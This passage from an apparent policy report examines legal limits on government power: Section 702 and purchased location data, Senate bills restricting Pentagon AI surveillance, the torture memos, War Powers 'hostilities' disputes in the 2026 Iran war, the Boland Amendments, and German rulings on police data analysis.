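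In both cases the government had *demanded* the data, so neither decision settles whether it needs a warrant for data it buys. *Carpenter* also expressly does not address collection techniques that involve national security. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for commercial data. The agency had searched location data from phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. The Pentagon's manual on intelligence about Americans defines "publicly available" information to include anything the public can buy.

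The statutes have a similar gap. A 1986 law stops phone and internet companies from handing customers' records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't cover most brokers, who can buy data from apps and resell it. In 2024 the House voted 219–199 to require a court order before the government buys such data, but the Senate never took up the bill. Since April 2025, Justice Department rules have barred brokers from selling Americans' location data in bulk to buyers linked to China and several other countries, but no similar rule stops them from selling it to the Pentagon.

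### The lapse of Section 702

Under Section 702, agencies may target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect those foreigners' conversations with Americans, which they then search for particular Americans without a warrant. They have searched for protesters, lawmakers, journalists and 19,000 political donors, according to EIN Presswire's *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed*. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. In December 2024, a federal judge in New York supported the argument for a warrant, but the FISA court has rejected it, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*.

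Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. The House had passed a three-year renewal in April without a warrant requirement, but the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. The surveillance continues because the FISA court's existing approvals run until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* cites Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, who says that if the government applies for new approvals, the existing ones will stay in force until the court rules, even after that date. In late November some senators wanted to attach a renewal to the defense bill or another bill that Congress had to pass, which would probably prevent a separate vote on a warrant requirement.

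This sunset clause has not yet ended the power it applies to, but it has made companies more careful. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) reported in April that without a statute, some carriers might stop collecting data because they could be liable. In 2001, most carriers had required only a letter.

A secret ruling from March 2026 matters more for AI. The FISA court objected to filter tools that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals and written reasons the law requires for a search. FBI Director Kash Patel has told Congress that the bureau's searches are more than 99 percent compliant. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* objects that the agencies did not log their use of these filters as searches, so no audit would have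 counted that use. An AI system could widen this gap in oversight. If it reads all the collected messages and writes a daily summary that happens to name Americans, an agency could claim that nobody searched for them.

### Two ways to limit AI surveillance

Slotkin's bill in the U.S. Senate would require the Pentagon to have an "individualized, articulable legal basis" before it used AI to monitor, track, profile or target anyone in the country. The requirement would apply wherever the data came from, including purchased data. The test is a standard that borrows from the Supreme Court's 1968 ruling that police need "specific and articulable facts" to stop and frisk someone. But the bill requires a legal basis and does not mention facts. It doesn't specify how strong the basis must be or who approves it, and doesn't require anyone to write it down beforehand.

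Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate instead lists six purposes for which the Pentagon may not use AI on information about Americans in the United States:

- identifying a person across several sets of data;
- tracking a person or mapping their routines;
- mapping a person's contacts and associations;
- giving a person a risk or threat score;
- keeping a watchlist or file on a person;
- selecting a person for investigation, unless federal law expressly authorizes it and there is a documented reason.

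The list does not apply to cyber defense, to people who consent, or to force protection and counterintelligence work that deals with a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the Pentagon's people, bases or operations. Most of the list is easier to apply than Slotkin's test, because an engineer can tell whether a program produces a threat score.

Suppose 3,000 people protest outside an Army base. The base's security office buys phone location data, combines it with public posts, and has software score each protester's likelihood of violence from 0 to 100. Assume that three of them really are planning violence, and that the software flags all three but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It would then flag about 63 people, and the chance that any one of them was dangerous would be:

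3 / (3 + 0.02 × 2,997) ≈ 5 percent

Slotkin's bill forbids the scoring because the office lacks an individual basis for scoring nearly all the protesters. The scores could not supply that basis, because the office would need it before running the software. The bill also bans using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, but this adds little here because the office would say it also wanted to protect the base.

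Gillibrand's bill would explicitly forbid threat scores, but an exception would let the Pentagon use AI to "identify, assess, or warn of" a specific threat. Suppose 3,000 people plan to protest at a military site, and someone anonymously threatens to shoot the guards at the main gate on Saturday. Because the exception requires a threat but not a suspect, the Pentagon could argue that it may score all 3,000 protesters to find the sender. Slotkin's bill would still require a reason for scoring each person.

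| Use of AI by the Pentagon | Slotkin's bill | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Scores all the protesters, with no known threat | Forbidden | Forbidden for Americans |
| Scores all the protesters after an anonymous threat | Forbidden | Arguably allowed |
| Scores one man who publicly threatened the guards | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Scans traffic entering Pentagon networks for malware | Possibly forbidden | Allowed |
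| Maps an American's contacts under a FISA order, to stop an attack on a shopping mall | Allowed | Forbidden, read literally |

The last row is probably a drafting mistake. The reference to express legal authority appears only in the sixth item on Gillibrand's list, so a court order would not permit the other five uses. The exception for threats would not apply either, because a shopping mall is not a Pentagon asset. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it would have to obey these restrictions. Gillibrand could fix this by applying the reference to the whole list, though she would then need to specify that only a court order counts as express legal authority.

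Her bill also protects only "United States persons", mainly citizens and permanent residents, so the Pentagon could score a foreign student at the protest. The software may also have to identify a phone's owner to find out whether the bill protects them, and the bill forbids identifying the people it protects. Slotkin's bill avoids this problem by protecting anyone in the country.

Both bills handle disguised motives poorly. Gillibrand's bill separately bans AI analysis of purchased, public or leaked data for the "primary purpose of circumventing" legal protections that would otherwise apply. The security office would claim that its primary purpose was safety. It could also argue that it circumvented nothing, since no law requires a warrant for data that anyone can buy.

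The force protection exception needs particular care because the Pentagon has misused this purpose before. From 2003 its TALON database gathered reports of possible threats to military sites, some of which described peaceful antiwar protests. The Pentagon closed the database in 2007. Gillibrand's requirement of a specific and credible threat would rule out many such reports. Her bill would also require the same senior written approval for this kind of software as for targeting software.

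*Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a summary of the bill behind the Senate committee's text, describes a ban on "warrantless" monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting of people in the United States. The ban is the strictest of the three if it means that the Pentagon always needs a warrant, but it leaves out purchased data if it covers only cases where the law already requires one. The Arms Control Association considers the committee's text less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals.

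### Agencies outside the bills

These bills bind only the Pentagon. The FBI, immigration agencies and local police could buy the same location data and score the same protesters. The base commander could ask the county sheriff for the results and, under Slotkin's bill, could then argue that the Pentagon had not used AI. In Germany, by contrast, the constitutional court has limited automated data analysis by the police.

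This gap is large because civilian agencies deal with Americans more than the military does. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that its immigration and border agencies and the Secret Service had used purchased phone location data without completing the privacy assessments the law required. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* describes a November 2026 letter in which more than two dozen groups asked Congress to ban all government purchases of Americans' data from brokers. A government-wide ban on these purchases would be simpler to enforce than a limit on one department's software, because an auditor could check for invoices.

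### The case for broad analysis

Defenders of broad analysis argue that a government can't name suspects in advance if its task is to discover who they are. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Congress in January 2026 that nobody denies the "immense intelligence value" of Section 702. In NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026), he credits it with helping to disrupt terrorist attacks, trace fentanyl ingredients to China and identify Chinese hackers inside a network used by a major US transport hub. Intelligence agencies told House Republicans that Section 702 is often the main or only source where other collection methods would be very dangerous or costly, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*.

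In November 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. The FBI had intercepted his emails to an al-Qaeda preacher months earlier, but its analysts failed to connect some of them to him, partly because their software made this difficult. Better software might have saved lives, but Hasan's emails gave the FBI a reason to look at him in particular, so even a test as strict as Slotkin's would have allowed the analysis.

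The evidence for analyzing everyone's data is weaker. After September 2001, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls for years to find unknown contacts of terrorists. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, reported finding no case in which this program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board did find value in surveillance under Section 702, which starts from chosen foreign targets. Modern AI may get more out of bulk records than the NSA's software could in 2014, but the board's findings suggest that agencies should have to prove that it does before Congress lets them score large groups of people.

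## Three older limits tested in war: torture, hostilities and Contra funding

The officials who ran the warrantless wiretapping program relied mostly on secrecy, because the statute against it was fairly clear. Presidents under pressure more often claim to obey a law while interpreting one of its terms narrowly. The dispute over torture was about the meaning of "severe", the dispute over unauthorized wars was about the meaning of "hostilities", and the dispute over arming Nicaragua's Contra rebels was about which offices were "involved in intelligence activities". Congress has since fixed the wording on torture and partly fixed the wording on covert wars, but it has never defined "hostilities".

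### What counts as "severe" pain

Torture abroad by US officials has been a federal crime since 1994. The statute covers acts "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a prisoner. The penalty is up to 20 years in prison, or life imprisonment or execution if the prisoner dies. The statute describes severe mental suffering at some length but doesn't define severe pain.

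In 2002 the CIA wanted to use harsh methods on Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner it believed was a senior al-Qaeda leader, and asked whether its officers would be committing a crime. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) answered on 1 August in an opinion that John Yoo largely drafted and Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed. To interpret the word "severe" in the torture statute, Yoo and Bybee turned to health benefits laws that also use it. Those laws define a medical emergency by symptoms, "including severe pain", that would lead a sensible person to expect serious damage to an organ or bodily function without treatment. They concluded that pain amounts to torture only if it matches the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

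This reverses the logic of the health laws by using injury to measure pain. Those laws treat severe pain as a warning sign of injury. Drilling into a healthy tooth without an anesthetic would cause severe pain without threatening any organ.

The opinion also narrowed the statute in other ways. For an act to count as torture, severe pain had to be the interrogator's "precise objective", so knowing that it would probably result wasn't enough. Mental harm had to last for months or years. The opinion added that even if a method broke the law, Congress could not constitutionally apply that law to interrogations the president had ordered in wartime. A second opinion, dated the same day, approved ten methods for Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, which makes a person feel that he is drowning. It asserted that the waterboard "inflicts no pain or actual harm whatsoever". CIA officers used it on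 him at least 83 times that month.

The main opinion leaked in June 2004, and Jack Goldsmith, by then the head of OLC, withdrew it. In December, OLC issued a replacement that rejected the comparison with organ failure, but noted in a footnote that the methods it had already approved would remain lawful under the new reading. The much better definition of "severe" therefore changed nothing in practice, because the same office still applied it in secret.

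### From a standard to a closed list

Congress tried again with the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, which Senator John McCain pushed through the Senate by 90 votes to 9. The act set a rule for prisoners held by the Pentagon, whose interrogators could use only the techniques listed in the Army Field Manual. For everyone else in US custody, including the CIA's prisoners, it set a standard that forbade "cruel, inhuman, or degrading" treatment. The act defined that phrase as treatment the Constitution already prohibits, which courts often test by asking whether conduct "shocks the conscience".

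OLC had already secretly advised in May 2005 that the CIA's methods would pass such a test, partly because the result depended on how badly the government needed the information. President Bush then signed the act with a statement that he would interpret it consistently with his authority "to supervise the unitary executive branch and as Commander in Chief". This left him room to argue that some prisoner's case fell outside Congress's power, though he did not announce that he would break the law. In July 2007 OLC approved six methods for the CIA under the act, including slaps and keeping a prisoner awake for up to four days.

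Congress voted in 2008 to limit the CIA to the interrogation techniques in the Army Field Manual, but President Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama imposed the limit by executive order in January 2009, but a successor could easily have revoked the order. Section 1045 of the fiscal 2016 defense act made the limit a statute. When interrogators from any agency except federal law enforcement question someone the United States holds in an armed conflict, they may use only techniques that the manual authorizes and lists. The manual contains 19 techniques, most of them ways of talking to a prisoner, and expressly forbids waterboarding, beatings, mock executions and the use of dogs.

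A CIA officer can now check a proposed method against the list without asking what "severe" means. But the list has weak points. The Pentagon can revise it, because the statute accepts a "similar successor" manual, but the techniques cannot involve force or threats, and it must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. An appendix allows interrogators to isolate some prisoners and requires only four hours of continuous sleep a day, which a United Nations committee criticized in 2014. The statute also covers only prisoners in US custody. In 2017 the Associated Press reported that Americans had questioned detainees in Yemen at prisons where Emirati forces and their allies tortured people. The Pentagon confirmed the questioning but denied that its personnel took part in abuse.

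The list has held up better than the standards did. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 on bringing back waterboarding, and in January 2017 his aides drafted an order to reconsider the manual and the CIA's secret prisons. McCain replied that "the law is the law". Trump never signed the order, and there is no public evidence that the CIA has gone back to the old methods. The statute is probably only part of the reason, since Trump's defense secretary opposed torture and CIA officers had seen colleagues spend years under investigation.

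None of those investigations led to charges over a method OLC had approved. The Detainee Treatment Act gave interrogators a defense if they reasonably relied on legal advice, and in 2009 the attorney general ruled out prosecuting anyone who followed that advice in good faith. A special prosecutor examined the treatment of about 100 prisoners and closed the last cases in 2012. Justice Department ethics investigators found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official reduced the finding to poor judgment. The first person convicted under the torture statute, in 2008, was the son of a former president of Liberia.

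### The clock that starts with "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets precise deadlines. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities" or a situation where they are clearly imminent. Unless Congress authorizes the operation, the president must end it within 60 days of the date the report was due or submitted, whichever is earlier. A president who certifies that troops need more time to withdraw safely gets up to 30 more days.

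Congress left "hostilities" undefined, but the 1973 House report explains that the drafters preferred the word to "armed conflict" because it was broader. They meant it to include "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired". Thirty-eight senators quoted the report in a letter of 7 June 2026 (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

Presidents of both parties have used narrower readings, which Executive Functions' *Trump’s Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* traces back to the 1980s. During the Tanker War of 1987 and 1988, the Reagan administration reported each clash with Iran separately and treated each as closed, so the 60-day clock never ran out.

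The boldest reading of "hostilities" came in 2011, after US aircraft joined the bombing of Libya on 19 March and the 60 days ran out on 20 May without a vote of Congress. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators in June that the operation had not amounted to "hostilities" at the deadline because the mission was limited, US forces were barely exposed to danger, there was little risk of escalation, and the military means were modest. Yet US aircraft were still bombing. By Koh's reasoning, a president may attack for longer without a vote when US forces are safer, and the harm to the people being bombed has little bearing on the limit.

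The acting head of OLC and the Pentagon's general counsel reportedly disagreed with Koh, but Obama chose the reading that let the operation continue. The House did not enforce the limit either. On 24 June it voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the Libya operation, but the same day it voted 238 to 180 against restricting its funding.

### The clock in the Iran war

President Trump attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and reported it on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. A ceasefire had begun on 7 April. The day before the deadline, Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". On 1 May, Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated", according to CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026).

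Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that by giving a date on which hostilities began, the letter conceded that the clock had started, which earlier presidents had avoided conceding. The only question left was whether hostilities had ended, and the facts were against Trump. The Navy had been blockading Iran's ports since 13 April and had fired into the engine room of an Iranian ship on 19 April. More than 50,000 US troops remained in the region, and Hegseth had said they could resume the war "at the push of a button". In April the State Department's own legal adviser had written that a war isn't over while the parties still threaten to resume it if talks fail.

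On 7 July US forces began a new wave of strikes. Trump called them "defensive" and "limited" in a letter of 10 July, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). The administration seemed to be treating the strikes as new hostilities with their own 60-day limit, a tactic that Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* calls "salami-slicing". If that is allowed, a president who repeatedly fights for 59 days and pauses for a week can be at war for almost 90 percent of the year without reaching day 60.

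By early September the second count had run out too. When the Senate voted again on 19 November, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that the current operation did not meet the legal definition of hostilities, according to Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026). Officials and their allies had now argued in turn that hostilities had ended, that new ones had begun, and that there were none, although nobody disputed that the limit was 60 days.

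On 23 June the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to withdraw, the first time both chambers had passed such a measure. But it was a concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president for signature and, since *INS v. Chadha*, probably isn't binding. The next day the Senate rejected a joint resolution that would have been binding if enacted. Similar measures failed by 49 to 50 in September and 48 to 51 in November.

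No court has ever enforced the 60-day limit. An Iranian-American group sued on 24 September to challenge the war's constitutionality, citing injuries to its members' relatives in Iran, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*. Eight bereaved Iranians have since joined, including the father of a girl killed at the school in Minab. Common Dreams' *In ‘Pioneering’ Case, Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault* reports that the plaintiffs have asked for a ruling without a trial. In May, only Democratic members of Congress were reported to be considering a suit. Anderson thought then that service members and some states might establish standing more easily than legislators. Service members face the danger themselves, though a transfer could end their case. Some states may have to refund tuition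 when the military calls up students at their universities.

Two reform bills from the Biden years would define "hostilities" and let a president act without Congress only against a sudden attack or the immediate threat of one, for 20 days by default. Funding would end automatically for any operation that ran past that limit or was not defensive. The automatic cutoff may matter more than the definition, because opponents of a war now need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, whereas under these bills a president would need a majority to continue.

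### The ban on arming the Contras

In the early 1980s the CIA armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Representative Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, wrote a series of limits on this support into spending laws, and each closed a gap in the one before.

| Law | What it limited | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | CIA and Pentagon support "for the purpose of overthrowing" the government | The administration said its purpose was to stop arms reaching rebels in El Salvador |
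| December 1983 | Spending above $24 million in the fiscal year | The CIA could spend freely up to the cap |
| October 1984 | Any spending with the purpose or effect of supporting the war, "directly or indirectly" | It named the CIA, the Pentagon and any other "agency or entity" that was "involved in intelligence activities" |

The 1984 text no longer depended on anyone's purpose, and Boland told the House that it had no exceptions. But the National Security Council (NSC) staff, who advise the president inside the White House, had already begun taking over the CIA's role. Oliver North, a Marine officer on that staff, obtained money, weapons and military advice for the Contras.

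In 1985 the lawyer for a small White House oversight board concluded in a classified opinion that the ban did not cover the NSC, because Reagan's executive order on intelligence did not list it among the intelligence agencies. The lawyer also relied on North's denial that he was giving the Contras military help. The argument from the order was weak, because the same order made the NSC the highest body for the "review of, guidance for and direction to" intelligence work, and it is hard to direct an activity without being involved in it.

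The White House also argued that the ban applied only to money Congress had appropriated. Saudi Arabia gave the Contras $32 million and Taiwan gave $2 million. At least $3.8 million more came from secret sales of US missiles to Iran. None of this money was in any agency's budget, but agency budgets did pay for North's salary and secure telephones, which the ban on "indirectly" supporting the Contras would seem to cover. At a meeting in June 1984, Secretary of State George Shultz had warned Reagan that another official thought it would be an "impeachable offense" to ask foreign governments for money.

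In 1985 and 1986, legislators asked about press reports of North's activities, and his superiors assured them in writing that the staff was obeying the law. The operation ended only after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane in October 1986 and captured an American crewman. By then Congress had voted to resume military aid.

The Boland Amendments had no penalty of their own, and nobody was convicted of violating them. Lawrence Walsh, an independent prosecutor, charged 14 people, mostly with lying to Congress, obstruction or financial crimes. He also accused North of conspiring to run the illegal war, but had to drop that charge when the government refused to release classified evidence. Eleven people were convicted, but North and his superior, John Poindexter, won their appeals because testimony they had given to Congress under immunity might have tainted their trials. President George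 H. W. Bush pardoned four of the others convicted, along with two men still awaiting trial. Only one of the 14 went to prison, for tax offenses.

Congress fixed part of the wording in 1991. A president must now sign a written finding for covert action by any "department, agency, or entity" of the government, and the finding must disclose whether outsiders will help pay for the action. Republicans on the congressional committees that investigated the affair, led by Representative Dick Cheney, had instead argued that Congress could not use its spending power to control the president's dealings with other countries.

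### Funding bans that work

Some funding bans have worked. In 1973 Congress barred money for US combat "in or over or from off the shores of" Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam after 15 August. Nixon, who had vetoed an earlier cutoff, accepted that date, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. The ban specified a date, a place and an activity, and applied regardless of motive or agency. It also helped that reporters in Cambodia could see whether bombs were falling. The Pentagon had bombed the country in secret in 1969 and 1970, when few outsiders could notice.

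The same drafting problem has returned with Iran. On 1 December 2026 three Democratic senators announced an amendment to a government funding bill to cut off money for the war, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026). Truthout's *Democrats Unveil Language to Cut Off Funding for “Offensive” Strikes on Iran* reports that the amendment targets "offensive" operations and names the blockade as one of the uses of force it would end. Some Republicans would stop the strikes but keep the blockade. Jewish Insider's *Democrats leading push to defund Iran war also want to end blockade* (2026) reports that Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine consider a blockade offensive by definition, so the ban would end it even without naming it. Given the earlier argument over "hostilities", it would be unwise to rely on that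 definition instead of naming the blockade.

The amendment also exempts defense against attacks on US forces, and Trump described the July strikes as "defensive". If the blockade continued and Iran fired on the ships enforcing it, the US response would be defensive too. Another exemption, for intelligence activities, could allow a covert war like the Contra war unless the text rules that out. Damian Murphy of the Center for American Progress said it is hard to write language "an administration can’t drive a truck through" (Kelly 2026, *Democrats’ Plan to End Funding for Iran War*). Senator Peter Welch has also pointed out that the president can move money around within the Pentagon. Congress had not voted on the amendment by 5 December, and the government's funding was due to run out on 11 December.

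### The four questions applied

| | Torture statute of 1994 | Field Manual list of 2015 | 60-day clock | Contra ban of 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one tell in advance what it forbids? | Only in extreme cases | Yes, for prisoners in US custody | The number is clear, but its trigger is not | Yes for the CIA, disputed for the White House |
| Who interprets it? | OLC, in secret | Any reader, though the Pentagon can revise the list | The president's lawyers | A White House lawyer, in secret |
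| Who can stop a breach? | The president, or officials who refuse | Interrogators who know the list | In practice, two-thirds of both chambers | Congress, once it finds out |
| What follows a breach? | No charges over approved methods | No publicly known breach | Votes and lawsuits | Convictions for related crimes, half of them later undone |

Secret interpretation did more damage in these cases than vague wording alone. The Contra ban was fairly well drafted, and a hostile reader would have easily refuted the opinion used to evade it. The administration has not published the OLC opinion behind its claim that hostilities with Iran had ended, although the 38 senators asked for it. Executive Functions' *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President on War Powers* offers a draft resolution in which Congress would reject by name OLC's broadest opinions on the use of force. The resolution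 wouldn't bind a president, but it would make it harder to cite Congress's silence as agreement.

### Does the law or politics restrain presidents?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that law does little to control modern presidents because legislators and judges act too slowly and know too little, but that presidents are still constrained by their need for votes, public trust and allies. Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* argues similarly about the use of force, since OLC's opinions permit almost anything and the courts stay out. Congress and the public have pushed back over Vietnam, Lebanon and Somalia, but usually only after a disaster. Defense One's *Why the War Powers Resolution deadline doesn’t actually constrain presidents* (2026) calls the 60-day deadline "a toothless milestone".

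Jack Goldsmith, who withdrew the torture opinion, reached a different conclusion in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argues that courts, inspectors general, reporters and government lawyers forced real changes in detention, interrogation and surveillance after 2001, and that presidents of both parties then had to work within them. His career supports this argument, but it also shows how much depended on who held the job.

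Anderson finds a weaker restraint in the Iran war. Trump publicly called the 60-day limit unconstitutional, yet he claimed in his letter to Congress to have met it. Anderson calls this "conspicuous compliance", in which presidents stretch the text but also adjust the pace and scale of their operations so that the stretched reading looks plausible. Openly defying the limit would invite a lawsuit that the executive branch might lose, and it would anger the legislators whose funding the war needs. The Pentagon put the war's cost at $48.3 billion by mid-November. POGO, a watchdog group, notes that OLC itself accepted in 1980 that Congress could impose the limit. At a seminar reported by Brookings, a former government lawyer described the 60-day limit as the most concrete reference point for OLC's own test of when an operation is large enough to need a vote in Congress.

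The record of short operations doesn't settle the dispute. Just Security counted nearly 40 reports to Congress since 1973 on hostilities that presidents described as protective or as responses to threats, and 30 of those operations ended within two days. The deadline may have kept them short, but most rescues and evacuations would be short anyway. Presidents don't report operations that their lawyers talked them out of, so a list of famous breaches will always make the law look weaker than it is.

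The votes of individual senators are better evidence. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, first voted to end the Iran war on 30 April and gave the deadline as her reason. Thom Tillis of North Carolina switched to yes in September because 60 days had passed since the July notice, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026). The 60-day deadline gave both senators a reason to break with their party without calling the war a mistake. Their votes fit the general pattern described in Executive Functions' essay on the May letter, in which only politics restrains the president but the law affects the politics "at least a bit". That effect was not enough to change the outcome in Iran. Tillis voted no in November, calling the new resolution "just a statement from Congress", and said he would use the funding process instead, according to CBS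 News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*.

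## European limits on police and other high-stakes uses

In the American disputes over torture, hostilities and the Contras, the president's lawyers decided what each limit meant, and judges rarely reviewed their decisions. In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court makes the final decision, and in February 2023 it struck down two state laws on police data analysis. The European Union added a statute in 2024, the AI Act, which bans some uses outright and sets heavy fines. The act excludes military uses, and in July 2026 legislators postponed its duties for high-risk systems six days before most of them were due to start.

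### The 2023 ruling on police data analysis

German police forces keep case files, phone records and witness statements in separate databases. Hesse was the first state to buy Gotham, a program from the US company Palantir that links such databases and searches them together. It passed a law authorizing this kind of analysis in 2018 (Bäuerle, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, 2026), and Hamburg passed a nearly identical one in 2019. Hesse's police ran thousands of analyses a year, while Hamburg's had not yet used the power when the court ruled.

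Both laws affected the right to informational self-determination, which lets people decide in principle who may know and use their personal data. The Bundesverfassungsgericht derived this right from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and personal freedom in a 1983 case about the census. According to the court's summary of its 2023 judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), analysis interferes with the right of everyone whose data the software processes.

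Suppose a woman reports a burglary and leaves her phone number. If software later links the number to a neighbor suspected of dealing drugs, the police are using the number for a purpose unrelated to the burglary. The link is also information that no officer had before. With enough data, such links can add up to a nearly full profile of a person.

The court accepted that the police may need this kind of software, because evidence of planned attacks can be impossible to find by hand in time, but it objected to the conditions for using it. Both laws allowed analysis to prevent serious crimes after a "case-by-case assessment", but didn't specify what the assessment had to establish. For powers this broad, the court required at least an "identifiable danger" to life, liberty or something of similar importance. In its case law, this means that facts already point to a particular kind of harm and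 to certain people who may be involved, even if the harm is not imminent.

A tip that a named man is collecting chemicals for a bomb would probably meet this threshold. The two laws could have allowed a search of every record for people whose travel and contacts resemble those of past bombers, even though such a search would not meet it.

Hesse's police told the court that they used the software more narrowly than the law allowed, only after a crime or a suspected crime that they expected to recur. The court still ruled against the law, partly because it judged what the text permitted. It also didn't matter that the police didn't yet have software that could do everything the laws allowed, because neither law ruled out self-learning software or predictions of how dangerous a person was. The Pentagon's directive takes nearly the opposite approach when it exempts a drone with a locked autonomous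 mode on the grounds that nobody intends to unlock it.

Legislators can choose between a powerful tool with a strict threshold and a weaker tool with a looser one:

| What the law lets the software do | What must justify its use |
|---|---|
| Combine almost any data by almost any method | An identifiable danger to life, liberty or similarly weighty interests |
| Use limited data and limited methods | An identifiable danger to less weighty interests, or a lower threshold to protect the weightiest |
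| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, but faster | Respect for the purpose for which the police collected the data |

The legislature must set the main limits on data and methods itself. It may leave details to the authorities, but it must then require them to document and publish the rules they adopt. Secret opinions like those the Office of Legal Counsel wrote on torture could not meet that requirement.

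The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own under certain conditions until 30 September 2023. Officers had to explain in writing, for each analysis, why the case qualified, and they could not include data from wiretaps, undercover agents or similarly intrusive methods. An inspector could have checked both conditions from the files.

The people who brought the case did not have to prove that the police had analyzed their data. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the civil rights group GFF, told Eickstädt and Kurz in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026) that people can challenge a secret surveillance law directly, within a year of its taking effect, if they show a heightened likelihood of being affected. The US Supreme Court, by contrast, dismissed *Clapper* because the plaintiffs could not show that harm was nearly certain. The German route is still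 narrow because the constitutional court agrees to decide only a small share of the complaints it receives, which numbered 4,722 in 2025.

### How legislators responded

Hesse passed a new law before the deadline. Other states and the federal government then began drafting their own powers, which Bäuerle calls a wave of legislation. He counts almost three dozen earlier rulings on security agencies' data powers in which the court also asked for changes to the law without banning the tool outright. A legislature can therefore read such a ruling as instructions for writing the next law.

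North Rhine-Westphalia is the clearest example. GFF challenged its law in October 2022, before the Hesse ruling. The state rewrote the law in late 2025, and the case ended in February 2026 without a decision on the old version. The new version goes further by allowing self-learning systems and the use of police data to train AI, according to *Automatisierte Datenanalyse in NRW*, a report on the news site netzpolitik.org. The state's data protection commissioner, Bettina Gayk, doubts that it is constitutional and complains that legislators ignored every objection she raised. When the state first introduced the software, officials argued that it was a mild intrusion because it did not use AI.

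In November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia replaced Palantir with Celonis, a Munich company, while Bavaria decided to keep Palantir for now, according to Abendzeitung's *NRW setzt auf Münchner Polizei-Software*. The switch reduces North Rhine-Westphalia's dependence on an American supplier but does not change the legal powers of its police.

GFF also filed complaints against Hesse's new law in 2024 and Bavaria's in 2025. GFF's *Black box Palantir* objects that Bavaria's police analyze data about people they never suspected of a crime, without adequate controls. Both cases were still pending on 1 December 2026. Hesse has since widened its law again to allow AI, which the 2023 judgment covered in little detail. Görlitz hopes the court will now address AI in more detail.

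Legal scholars mostly blame the legislators. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislators have made so little use of the court's suggestions, especially limits on which databases the software may include. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the police already interfere seriously with people's rights when they permanently pool the records of suspects, victims and witnesses, before anyone runs a search. He considers laws that set no storage limits unconstitutional for that reason alone.

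The federal government wants similar powers for criminal investigations and for its own police forces. According to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026), the criminal procedure bill allows an analysis only when a serious offense is suspected and an officer starts it manually. The platform may not connect directly to the internet or to non-police registers, and no decision that seriously harms a person may rest on the software alone. The government argues that officers now have to check each database separately, which ties up staff and leads to errors. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, sent the bills to committee on 8 July.

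These conditions are more specific than those in Hesse's 2018 law. In *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, Brüning (2026) still considers the thresholds too low and objects that no judge has to approve the measures. In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) finds that the federal plans leave open how people will control the software and how someone it wrongly flags can get a remedy.

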